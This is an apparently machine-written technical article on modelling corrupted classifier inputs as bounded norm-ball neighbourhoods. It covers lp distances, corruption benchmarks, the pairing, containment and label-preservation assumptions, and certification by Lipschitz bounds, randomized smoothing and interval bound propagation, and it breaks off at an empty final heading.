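# Modelling Corrupted Inputs as a Bounded Neighbourhood of a Clean Input: Assumptions, Bounds and Failures

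## Corruptions, distances and the neighbourhood model

In machine learning, robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when something disturbs its input. The disturbance may be accidental, as when a camera shakes or a lens frosts over, or deliberate, as when an attacker edits a file. Any proof of robustness must specify which disturbances it covers. The most common approach is to assume that the disturbed input lies within a fixed distance of the undisturbed one, and to prove the result for every point within that distance.

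Most of the models discussed here are classifiers. A classifier is a function f that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "ship". The input is a list of numbers. For example, a colour image in the widely used CIFAR-10 data set has 32×32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The values are scaled here to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full intensity).

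Write x for the clean input, the image as it would be without the corruption, and x' for the corrupted input, the image that the classifier receives. The neighbourhood model is the statement

x' ∈ N(x),

where the neighbourhood N(x) is the set of corrupted inputs that the model allows for x. In principle N(x) can be any set. In practice it is usually a ball, and a ball needs a distance.

### Four ways to measure a change

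The usual distances belong to one family, the ℓp norms. For a number p of at least 1,

‖x' − x‖p = ( |x'₁ − x₁|^p + … + |x'd − xd|^p )^(1/p),

where d is the number of values in the input. With p = 1 the formula adds up the sizes of all the changes. With p = 2 it gives ordinary Euclidean distance. As p grows the largest single change dominates, and the ℓ∞ distance is simply that largest change. The ℓ0 distance counts how many values changed and ignores by how much. It is not a norm in the mathematical sense, and neither is any other member of the family with p below 1, though researchers use the word for them anyway, as Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, admit to doing.

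The norm ball of radius ε around x contains every x' with ‖x' − x‖p ≤ ε. The ball is round when p = 2 and a cube when p = ∞, because in the latter case each value can change by up to ε independently of the others.

The four distances can differ sharply on which of two changes is larger. For example, one change could brighten a 32×32 colour image by adding 0.1 to every value, assuming no value starts above 0.9, so that none exceeds the maximum of 1. Another could raise a single value in the original image by 0.5.

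| Distance | Every value raised by 0.1 | One value raised by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 3,072 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | 307.2 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 | 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Certain radii have become standard for this kind of image. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, set ε for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (about 0.031) for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. The brightened image lies outside both balls, at roughly three times the first radius and eleven times the second, although it is only slightly brighter and still plainly shows a frog. To fit inside the ℓ2 ball, a uniform brightening would have to stay below about 0.009, or roughly two steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale used in image files.

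The ℓ2 distance also depends on the size of the image. The same brightening of a 224×224 colour photograph, which has 150,528 values, gives an ℓ2 distance of nearly 39, while the ℓ∞ distance stays at 0.1. An ℓ2 radius therefore means little without the number of values in the input. Siedel and colleagues class brightening as an ℓ∞ corruption because it applies the same change to every pixel, but this does not show whether the change fits within any particular radius.

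### Average case and worst case

"Robust" has two meanings in this literature, and only one of them involves a ball. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set them side by side. Let D be the distribution from which clean inputs x and their correct labels y come, and let C be a collection of corruption functions, each of which turns a clean image into a corrupted one (one adds fog, another blurs), together with the frequency of each. Corruption robustness is then

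E over c from C of [ P over (x, y) from D of ( f(c(x)) = y ) ],

the classifier's expected accuracy when chance picks the corruption. For adversarial robustness they gave the formula

min over ‖δ‖p < b of [ P over (x, y) from D of ( f(x + δ) = y ) ],

the accuracy that remains under the most damaging additive change δ within a small budget b.

Read literally, the second formula applies the same δ to all inputs. Most work lets the attacker choose a different δ for each input. Croce and colleagues accordingly define robust accuracy as the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. Robust error is one minus that share.

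A linear classifier is the simplest illustration of how far apart the average and the worst case can be. Suppose it multiplies each of the 3,072 values by a weight of either m or −m and decides by whether the sum is positive, and suppose a corruption moves every value by 8/255. If each value moves in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by 8/255 × 3,072 × m, about 96m. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the sum typically shifts by 8/255 × √3072 × m, about 1.7m. The two corrupted images are equally far from the clean one in all four distances. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used the worst-case part of this calculation to argue that many tiny changes can add up to a large change in output whenever the input has enough dimensions, and that random noise is a poor substitute for an attack for the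 same reason.

Corruption robustness needs a concrete C, and Hendrycks and Dietterich built one. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of algorithmically generated corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The types fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
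- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 main types comes at five severities, from barely visible to very strong, which makes 75 corruptions. Where possible, the program also varies the result at a fixed severity, so that no two images have the same fog pattern, for example. CIFAR-10-C is the version for 32×32 images. Researchers can use four further types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) to tune a method without using the test set. Under the rules, they should not train on the 15 main types.

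To score a network, Hendrycks and Dietterich summed its error rates over the five severities of each corruption type, divided each sum by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012, and averaged the 15 ratios. The division keeps hard corruptions such as fog from outweighing mild ones such as brightness. Croce and colleagues instead use the plain average accuracy over types and severities. Both methods give every type equal weight by convention, since no one has measured how often frost occurs compared with motion blur and set the weights to match.

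This design does not set a radius. Severity is a setting of the program that produces the fog or blur, and the resulting distance between x and x' is not fixed in advance. The benchmark does keep one feature of the neighbourhood model, in that each corrupted image x' has a known clean image x, the photograph from which the program made it.

### Where the bounded set came from

Control engineers replaced random noise with bounded sets well before deep learning. They needed to estimate the state of a moving system, such as the position and velocity of an aircraft, from imperfect measurements. The standard approach gave the errors a known probability distribution. Schweppe (1968), in *Recursive state estimation*, assumed only that the errors were bounded in magnitude or energy. His motivating case was tracking an evasive target. With only these bounds, the estimate is a set of possible states,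 an ellipsoid that always contains the true state.

Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), who credit Hans Witsenhausen with taking this approach first, distinguished a limit on the total energy of the disturbances over time from a separate limit at each instant. These limits resemble the later ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls fairly closely, since the first caps a sum of squares and the second caps every term. For the energy limit, the centre of their ellipsoid follows the same equations as the Kalman filter, the standard estimator for random noise, so the weaker assumption required almost no extra computation.

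Optimisation theorists took up the idea under the name "uncertainty sets". *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) traces it to a 1973 paper by Allen Soyster. Little work followed for two decades, until a revival around 1997. The book's opening example is a standard test problem, a linear programme with 1,000 variables. When the imprecise coefficients of one constraint were wrong by 0.1%, the supposedly optimal solution could violate that constraint by as much as 450% of its required value. Random errors of the same size broke the constraint in half of the trials, with a mean violation of 125%. The remedy is to specify a set U of possible data and accept only solutions that satisfy the constraints for every member of U. *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2006) describes such data as "uncertain-but-bounded", close to the phrase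 in Schweppe's subtitle.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) brought the ball into machine learning by finding counterexamples to the assumption that, for a small enough ε, an image within distance ε of a training image should get the same label. The assumption rested on the fact that imperceptible changes do not normally turn one object into another. For an image x, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest ℓ2 change r that makes the network output a chosen wrong label while x + r stays a valid image. They found a hard-to-see change for every network and every sample they tried, and the resulting images are called adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable but left accuracy at about 50%, while tailored changes roughly a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy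 to zero.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave a reason for preferring ℓ∞. An image file with 8 bits per value discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier's output should not change when no value changes by more than the sensor or file format would discard. This argument justifies a radius of about 1/255, but not the 8/255 that later became customary. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 on handwritten digits because those pixels are nearly all ink or no ink and people can still read the altered digits.

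Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, joined this work to robust optimisation. They wrote S for the set of perturbations that the attacker may use and θ for the adjustable numbers inside the network, and posed training as the problem

min over θ of E over (x, y) from D of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where L, the loss, measures how wrong the output is. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the defence. In image classification S was meant to capture perceptual similarity, and Mądry and colleagues took the ℓ∞ ball as a natural first version of it, leaving fuller notions of similarity to later research. Their network for CIFAR-10 kept an accuracy of 46% against their strongest attacks. By 2021 the best entry on the RobustBench leaderboard had reached 66.56% at radius 8/255, against 92.23% on clean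 images. The formulation is still in use: *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as an x̃ that fools the network while ‖x − x̃‖ is very small.

### Why a ball

Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, give two reasons for describing uncertainty with a set. A set is the appropriate description in many applications, and the resulting problems are often easier to solve. Both reasons also apply to corrupted inputs.

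Modelling corruptions as a set means the analyst does not have to specify their distribution. Ben-Tal and colleagues point out that identifying a general distribution in many dimensions takes an unrealistic number of observations, and a 32×32 colour image has 3,072 dimensions. If the set is a ball around the clean input, the analyst only has to choose one number, the radius ε. A classifier that is correct at every point in the ball is correct with certainty under any distribution confined to it.

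The computational motive mattered at least as much. In a portfolio problem, Bertsimas and colleagues solved eight versions of the exact probabilistic formulation in about 5.2 hours in total, and 600 set-based versions in a little under ten minutes. For a linear classifier, the worst point of an ℓ∞ ball has a closed form and reduces the margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁, where w is the vector of weights. A deep network has no such formula, but projected gradient descent can search the ball for a bad point with little computation. It repeatedly moves x' a small step in the direction that increases the loss and, if the step leaves the ball, returns x' to the nearest point inside. In an ℓ∞ ball, this means clipping each value to the range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered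 tightly, which suggested that the search was coming close to the worst case.

Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly for ℓp balls is NP-hard, even for single-layer networks. An attack only searches the ball, so one that fails to find an adversarial example gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

The convenience is also conditional. Ben-Tal and colleagues explicitly assume that the decision maker is responsible for the consequences only when the actual data lie within U. Research on attacks can simply set the limit by rule, for example by forbidding attackers to exceed 8/255. No rule limits weather or sensor faults, so when the same ball models them, its radius is a factual claim about how far they move an image. The modest brightening worked out above already falls outside the ball.

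## The assumptions the model makes

Besides the radius for fog or sensor noise, the neighbourhood model makes four other assumptions about the world. Below, y(x) is the correct label of an input x, and D is the distribution of clean inputs from which the test data came.

1. Pairing: every corrupted input x' has a clean counterpart x. Formally, there is a joint distribution π of pairs (x, x') in which each x' occurs as often as it does in use.
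2. Common space: x and x' belong to one set, the classifier f accepts every member of that set, and any two members have a distance d(x, x').
3. Containment: x' ∈ N(x) for every pair that can occur. If N(x) is a ball, this means d(x, x') ≤ ε with probability 1 under π.
4. Label preservation: y(x') = y(x) for every pair that can occur.
5. Unchanged clean distribution: the clean members x of the pairs follow D.

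Probability theorists call π, the joint distribution of x and x', a coupling. A coupling always exists, since x and x' can be drawn independently, so the pairing assumption restricts little until containment requires x and x' to be close. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) links this requirement to the ∞-Wasserstein distance W∞, which is roughly the smallest radius r such that one distribution can be turned into the other without moving any probability farther than r. W∞ ≤ ε holds exactly when some coupling keeps x and x' within ε of each other with probability 1.

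The clean members of such a coupling must follow D, so this inequality combines the assumptions of pairing, containment and the unchanged distribution. Theorists find this useful, and both *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) and *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) build on it. It is less useful to an engineer, who would need different evidence for each assumption.

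The coupling also need not match a corrupted image with its true original. Any close clean image with the same label is enough to bound an error rate. Pydi and Jog ensure that the labels match by imposing the condition separately for each label, so that corrupted images of frogs pair with clean images of frogs.

Whether a corruption preserves the label depends on what "the correct label of x'" means. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) takes it to be the label that a person would probably give the altered image, which may differ from the original label. The label can also be defined by the object in front of the camera. Under this definition, accidental corruptions such as fog always preserve the label, even when nobody could recognise the object in the image. However, the same input can then require two different labels. If a clean image of a frog and a clean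 image of a ship are less than 2ε apart, the point halfway between them belongs to both balls, and no classifier can return both labels there. Pydi and Jog note that, with two classes, a robust error of zero is possible only if the classes are at least 2ε apart.

### Which conclusion needs which assumption

A certificate at x proves that f is constant on N(x). Verification researchers write such results as conditionals. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) pairs an input specification Φ with an output specification Ψ, and the property to prove is that every input satisfying Φ produces an output satisfying Ψ. For robustness, Φ is the condition that x' lies within ε of x. The proof does not show whether the inputs met in use satisfy Φ. Containment is the assumption that they do, and it is meaningful only if each input has a partner x and a distance is defined between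 them.

The argument for a correct answer is then a chain of three equalities:

f(x') = f(x) = y(x) = y(x').

The equality f(x') = f(x) follows from containment and the certificate, f(x) = y(x) from a correct answer on the clean input, and y(x) = y(x') from label preservation. Even when the three equalities do not all hold, the answer at x' can still be correct by chance, for example when the classifier errs at x and the corruption changes the true label to the one the classifier gave.

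| Conclusion | Pairing, common space and containment | Certificate at x | Correct answer at x | Label preservation | Unchanged clean distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output stays the same: f(x') = f(x) | needed | needed | not needed | not needed | not needed |
| The output is correct: f(x') = y(x') | needed | needed | needed | needed | not needed |
| The error rate in use is at most the robust error under D | needed | not needed for every x | not needed for every x | needed | needed |

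In the bottom row, the tester counts an input that lacks a certificate or a correct answer as a failure, which raises the bound but does not invalidate it. Containment and label preservation may also fail occasionally, and the error-rate inequality adds a term to the bound for these failures.

Recent definitions of robustness differ in what they require of the output. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) requires only that the output stay the same across the ball, citing sensor noise and uncleaned data as the reason. A network that returned "ship" for every image would meet this requirement at every input. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) also requires the output to match the clean input's recorded label. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) likewise counts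 an example as a loss if the classifier is wrong at the clean input x or changes its output within the ball.

Neither version compares the output with the correct label of x'. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the literature by whether researchers compare f(x') with the classifier's output on the clean input, f(x), the clean input's correct label, y(x), or the corrupted input's correct label, y(x'). The three comparisons agree if the classifier is correct on clean inputs (which the paper calls initial correctness) and nearby inputs share a correct label (truth proximity). Otherwise they can differ widely.

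Changing a classifier's output can take more changes to the input than making the classifier wrong. Suppose the inputs are strings of random bits, and the correct label is "yes" when ten particular bits are all 1, but a classifier returns "yes" only when those ten and thirty others are all 1. The classifier is right on 99.9% of strings, because both rules nearly always give "no". By the formula of Diochnos and colleagues, changing its output takes 20 flipped bits on average. Making it wrong takes only five on average, because about half of the ten decisive bits are 0, and setting those to 1 changes the correct label to "yes" while the classifier still returns "no". Measuring only the stability of the output would therefore overstate the safe distance fourfold.

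Correctness depends on comparing the classifier's output at x' with y(x'), but y(x') is rarely available. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) favours this comparison because the usual definition can assign a positive risk even to a classifier that is identical to the true labelling. The usual definition is more practical, though, because scoring an input requires only the classifier and the label of x. No dataset has a label for every point of a ball in 3,072 dimensions, and label preservation allows the recorded label of x to be used for all of them.

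Each certificate covers only the neighbourhood of a tested input, so using certificates to estimate an error rate on new inputs requires a further assumption. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) states that certifying a set of balls gives no guarantee for unseen ones, and treats the result as an estimate of the network's overall robustness. For the estimate to carry over, the clean inputs in use must resemble the tested ones. Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023) assume this in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, where the test data come from the same clean distribution and are then altered by noise from a set N. They also account separately for the error from having finitely many samples. Their analysis suggests that adversarial training, the min-max method of Mądry and colleagues, overfits more than ordinary training does, so robust error measured on the training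 set is no substitute for robust error measured on fresh data.

Users can easily miss conditions like these. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position*, a paper on certified robustness and security, that describing robustness as "guaranteed" leads people to expect more than certificates can deliver, and that these expectations are themselves a security risk.

### Dropping one assumption at a time

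The following cases are constructed, and each breaks the assumption in question as simply as possible.

The model assumes *pairing*, meaning that each corrupted input has a clean counterpart x. This fails when a wildlife camera takes a dark, grainy picture of a nocturnal animal. No daylight picture of that scene ever existed, so there is no x at which to compute a certificate. One can imagine a daylight version, but nobody can measure how far the night picture lies from it.

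*Common space.* The model assumes that the clean and corrupted inputs lie in the same space, so that the distance between them is defined. Suppose a weather station records temperature, humidity and wind as (5, 80, 12), but the humidity sensor fails and the record becomes (5, –, 12). The difference between 80 and a blank is not a number, so the distance between the two records is undefined. Software can fill the blank with 0, which puts the records 80 apart, or with a long-run average of 75, which puts them 5 apart. The distance then depends more on the filler than on the fault.

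The containment assumption is that the corrupted input x' lies within a distance ε of the clean input x. Suppose the input is a single number, with x = 0 and ε = 1. The correct label is A for every number between −2 and 2, but the classifier returns A only from −1 to 1 and B everywhere else. It is correct at x and has a valid certificate for the whole ball, but it is wrong at x' = 1.01. The certificate does not limit how abruptly the output can change at the edge of the ball.

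The model assumes *label preservation*, meaning that every input in the ball has the same correct label as x. This fails if, for example, the correct label is "positive" above 0 and "negative" below it, with x = 0.3 and ε = 0.5. Any classifier that is correct at x and constant on the ball then returns "positive" at x' = −0.1, where the correct label is "negative", so better training cannot help. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) make this argument for images in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, and emphasise that robust accuracy as usually defined measures stability rather than correctness.

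The model assumes that the clean images behind the corrupted ones have the same distribution as the clean test set. Suppose a road-scene classifier is correct and has a certificate on every city image, but has no certificates on mountain images and fails on them whenever it snows. If the test set is 90% city and 10% mountain, the robust error is 10%. Because snow falls mainly in the mountains, 70% of snowy images show mountain roads. The error rate on snowy images is therefore 70%, even though each one lies in the neighbourhood of its snow-free counterpart and keeps its label.

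If the mix over the whole year remains 90 to 10, the bound of 10% holds for the year, even though the snow falls on the scenes where the classifier is weakest. Worst-case bounds allow the corruption to depend on the scene in any way. They fail when applied to the snowy days alone, because the clean scenes on those days do not follow D. Average-case measures are more sensitive to this dependence. The formula of Hendrycks and Dietterich draws the corruption at random, independently of the image, so it excludes snow that is more common in the mountains.

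### Choices made for convenience

The chain of equalities does not require N(x) to be a ball or to have a fixed radius. Four common restrictions simplify computation or reporting, and an analyst can drop any of them without losing the guarantee.

One assumption is that all inputs share a single radius. The argument applies to each x separately, so each x could have its own radius. *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation* (2020) does this for training data, with a known limit εᵢ on the perturbation of example i. A common radius makes leaderboards possible, but it has to suit inputs at different distances from a change of label. If one image lies 0.1 from the nearest change of label and another lies 3 away, a radius small enough for the first excludes most of the perturbations that would preserve the second's label.

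Using an ℓp norm also assumes that only the size of a change matters, not whether it blurs a picture of a fruit or moves the picture towards a different fruit. Muthukumar and colleagues replace the norm with a measure that depends on both the direction of the change and the image, so a large blur can count as less of a threat than a smaller change towards another class.

Wherever subtraction makes sense, any corrupted image x' can be written as x + δ with δ = x' − x, so the additive form alone is not restrictive. The restriction comes from allowing the same set of differences δ at every x. Blur violates this assumption because it leaves an image of a blank wall unchanged but greatly alters an image of fine stripes. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (Calian, Stimberg et al., 2021) lets the set of corrupted versions be an arbitrary function of x. It generates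 members of the set by passing the image through an image-to-image network, such as one built to sharpen pictures, after changing the network's weights by at most a fixed relative amount. This definition bounds the change in the weights and uses no norm on the pixels. The second assumption therefore requires a distance only when the neighbourhood is a ball. For a general N(x), it is enough that f accepts x' and that one can tell whether x' belongs to the set.

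Finally, a set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Norm balls are convex, and Muthukumar and colleagues keep their own sets convex so that the projection step of projected gradient descent stays efficient. The ℓ0 "ball" of images with at most one altered value is not convex, because the midpoint between an image with only its first value changed and one with only its second value changed has two changes. A certificate for that set would be just as valid, though perhaps harder to obtain.

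### No frequencies inside the ball

The model assumes nothing about how often each point of N(x) occurs. The tester counts x as a complete failure if even one point of N(x) produces an error, so the frequencies don't affect the result.

Bennouna and colleagues state that the average worst-case loss on a data set equals the largest expected loss over all distributions reachable by moving each data point within its neighbourhood. This average is therefore the tightest possible bound for an analyst who knows only the neighbourhoods, and improving on it requires information about frequencies.

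The worst-case error over a neighbourhood can be far higher than the error that random corruption causes. Diochnos and colleagues considered strings of n bits, all equally likely, and an arbitrary classifier that is wrong on 1% of them. They proved that changing about 1.17 × √n well-chosen bits per string is enough to raise the error to 50%, whatever the classifier and the true labelling. For 10,000 bits this is about 117 changes. If the 117 bits are instead picked at random, independently of the string, the altered strings are again all equally likely, so the error stays at exactly 1%. Both corruptions lie in the same neighbourhood, so the model gives the same worst-case figure for an attacker and for a noisy cable. An error here means that the output differs from the correct label of the altered string, so changes in the correct label do not explain the gap.

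Given the five assumptions, a low robust error implies few errors in use, but a high one gives little indication of how often accidental corruptions will cause errors. Estimating that frequency requires an assumption about the distribution of the corruption. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) makes such an assumption for random perturbations whose components may depend on one another. Its certificates require that the distribution have most of its probability within a box and not concentrate pathologically in small parts of it. This is much weaker than requiring the full distribution to be known, but it is still an assumption about how often different corruptions occur.

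## From a ball to a guarantee for a single input

Even a small norm ball contains infinitely many points, so nobody can certify it by testing every point. Certification instead relies on bounding how much the classifier's scores can change between x and the edge of the ball.

### A limit on how fast the scores change

Most classifiers compute a score for every label and return the label with the highest score. Let A be the label that f returns at the clean input x. For any input x', let M(x') be the score of A minus the highest score of any other label. f returns A wherever M is positive. The margin at x is m = M(x).

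A function is Lipschitz with constant L if the change in its output is never more than L times the distance between the two inputs. If M has this property, the certificate follows in three lines:

1. M(x') ≥ m − L‖x' − x‖, by the Lipschitz property.
2. M(x') ≥ m − Lε, because ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε. This line uses containment.
3. If ε < m/L, the right-hand side is positive, so f(x') = A.

With m = 2 and L = 4, the radius is 2/4 = 0.5. At a distance of 0.4, the margin is at least 2 − 4 × 0.4 = 0.4. At a distance of 0.6, the same formula gives a lower bound of −0.4, so the label may have changed, but it is also possible that the margin has not fallen at all.

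The L in the formula m/L must be a Lipschitz constant of the margin function. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with known Lipschitz constants, gives the ℓ2 radius as m/(√2 × L) because its L limits how fast the whole list of scores can change. The margin can change √2 times as fast as the list. If the score of A falls by t and a rival's score rises by t, the list moves a distance of √2 × t, but the margin shrinks by 2t. Using the tutorial's constant in m/L would therefore overstate the radius by 41%.

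A large margin alone does not guarantee a large radius. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies both the margin and L by ten, so the radius does not change. The hard part is finding L. For example, a network might take a single number x as input. Its first layer computes 2x and x, then applies a ReLU to each, which replaces negative values with 0. The results are h₁ and h₂, and the margin of label A is M = h₁ − h₂ − 0.3.

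For positive x this simplifies to M = x − 0.3, so the true constant is 1. At x = 0.5 the margin is 0.2, and the nearest change of label is exactly 0.2 away. A large network can't be simplified this way, and the method that needs little computation is to multiply the layers' constants. Here they are √5 and √2, so the product is about 3.16 and the certified radius shrinks to 0.063. Multiplying them assumes that each layer amplifies the previous layer's output in the worst possible direction, but the first layer moves h₁ and h₂ up or down together, while the second is most sensitive when they move in opposite directions.

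Researchers therefore build networks in which the product is accurate. A layer that multiplies its input by an orthogonal matrix preserves every ℓ2 distance, so its constant is exactly 1, and a stack of such layers has a constant of at most 1. Brau and colleagues describe several ways to keep the matrices orthogonal during training. A penalty keeps them only approximately orthogonal, while some optimisers keep them exactly orthogonal at every step. Training must also widen the margins, because a network with L = 1 and tiny margins produces certificates that are valid but too small to be useful. Certifying an input then takes only one evaluation of the trained network. The attention layers at the core of today's language models have no finite constant over all inputs unless designers modify them, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional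 networks.

The Lipschitz constant can also be local. Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, used the fact that many ReLUs output 0 at a given input and stay at 0 under small changes. Leaving out these ReLUs gave constants two to three times smaller than the global ones in typical settings. A local constant holds only within some distance r of x, so the certified radius is the smaller of r and m/L. Line 1 of the derivation now also requires containment.

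### Averaging over noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided analysing the network at all. Their method takes any base classifier f and builds a smoothed classifier g from it. To classify x, g considers copies of x with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every value, and returns the label that f gives most often:

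g(x) = the label k with the largest P( f(x + η) = k ), where η is the noise.

Suppose f returns A on these noisy copies with probability at least pA, and each other label with probability at most pB. Moving the input from x to x' = x + δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much these probabilities can change.

1. The proof uses no information about f except pA and pB, so it must cover the base classifier for which the move costs A the most votes. By an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics, that classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with A on the side that the cloud is leaving.
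2. Only the position along δ now matters. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For A to have probability pA at x, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(pA) ahead of x. After the move it lies ‖δ‖₂ closer, and the probability of A has fallen to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).
3. By the same reasoning, a rival's probability can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖₂/σ).
4. A keeps its lead as long as ‖δ‖₂ < R, where R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).
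5. If ‖x' − x‖₂ ≤ ε and ε < R, then g(x') = g(x) = A. This line uses containment.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are about 2.33 and −2.33, so R = 0.25 × 4.65 ≈ 1.16. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, this radius allows a change of 1.16/√3072 ≈ 0.021 per value, or about 5/255. The certificate covers an ℓ∞ ball of radius 5/255 but not the usual 8/255. This conversion between norms is crude, but *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that it gives state-of-the-art ℓ∞ certificates.

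The formula again divides a margin by a Lipschitz constant. Cohen and colleagues point to later proofs that Φ⁻¹ of a label's smoothed probability is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ. With these values as scores, the margin is 4.65 and the margin function has constant 2/σ = 4, so the radius is again 4.65/4 = 1.16. Smoothing therefore produces scores with a known Lipschitz constant, even though nobody can compute the original classifier's constant.

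Noisy copies of x typically lie far outside the ball. With σ = 0.5, their typical distance from x is 0.5 × √3072 ≈ 28, about 24 times the certified radius. The value pA = 0.99 means that f handles random noise of this size well on average, but the guarantee for g doesn't extend to distance 28. A base classifier trained only on clean images usually fails on such copies, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images.

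Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning label, then 100,000 fresh ones to find a lower limit on pA. They set pB to one minus that limit and allowed a 0.1% chance that the resulting radius was wrong. Sampling also caps the radius, because even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower limit on pA is about 0.99993. This gives R ≈ 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on their hardware.

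In use, the classifier estimates its vote from a smaller sample and abstains if the lead is too narrow to be reliable. A's lead can be very thin near the edge of the ball, so the classifier may abstain even on an input well inside R. The certificate guarantees only that the ideal g will not return a different label.

### Following the whole ball through the network

Interval bound propagation keeps a lowest and a highest possible value for every number that the network computes. It suits ℓ∞ balls, which are already boxes of this kind. For the one-number network above, with x = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the calculation runs as follows:

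1. The input x' lies between 0.4 and 0.6. This line uses containment.
2. Then h₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and h₂ between 0.4 and 0.6.
3. The margin is at least 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.1.

Because the lower limit is negative, the method gives no certificate, even though the margin never drops below 0.1 on this ball. The limit is too low because the method combined the lowest h₁, which occurs at x' = 0.4, with the highest h₂, which occurs at x' = 0.6. At ε = 0.05 the lower limit is 0.05, so the method certifies the input. The largest radius it can certify here is about 0.067, a third of the true distance. More refined methods bound each quantity by a linear function of the input, which takes into account that h₁ and h₂ rise and fall together.

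A complete verifier always either proves that the label is constant on the ball or returns a point where the label changes. A ReLU either passes its value on or outputs 0. Once the verifier fixes which of these each ReLU does, the network becomes a linear function, and finding its lowest margin over an ℓ∞ ball is a linear programme. Containment becomes the constraints xᵢ − ε ≤ x'ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + ε for every value i. In the example with ε = 0.1, both ReLUs pass their values on, the lowest margin is 0.1, and the verifier certifies the ball. With ε = 0.25, it would find a counterexample such as x' = 0.25.

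Thirty ReLUs allow more than a billion on-off patterns, so practical verifiers use bounds that are quick to compute to rule out most patterns, and split only the cases that remain undecided. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with this splitting and won the annual competition for neural-network verifiers every year from 2021 to 2025. Its users set a time limit, and an input not verified by then counts as uncertified.

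Rounding errors in computer arithmetic make computed certificates slightly less certain than the theorems behind them. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* cites a benchmark on these errors in which 3% of the verifiers' verdicts were wrong.

### No prediction beyond the radius

A classifier may keep the same label beyond its certified radius, which is only the distance covered by the proof. In the one-number network, multiplying the layer constants certifies a radius of 0.063, but the label does not change until the input is 0.2 below x. For inputs above x, the classifier always returns A, even at x' = 100.

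Cohen and colleagues proved that for any change longer than R, some base classifier with the same pA and pB would make the smoothed classifier g return a different label. These two probabilities alone therefore can't justify a larger radius. The theorem doesn't predict that a particular classifier will fail beyond R, because that classifier may be far more robust than the worst one with the same probabilities.

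Even an exact radius gives only the distance to the nearest failure. A camera or cable fault isn't chosen to push the input towards that failure, so it can move the input well past the certified radius and still leave the answer correct, as the random changes did for the linear classifier with 3,072 weights.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

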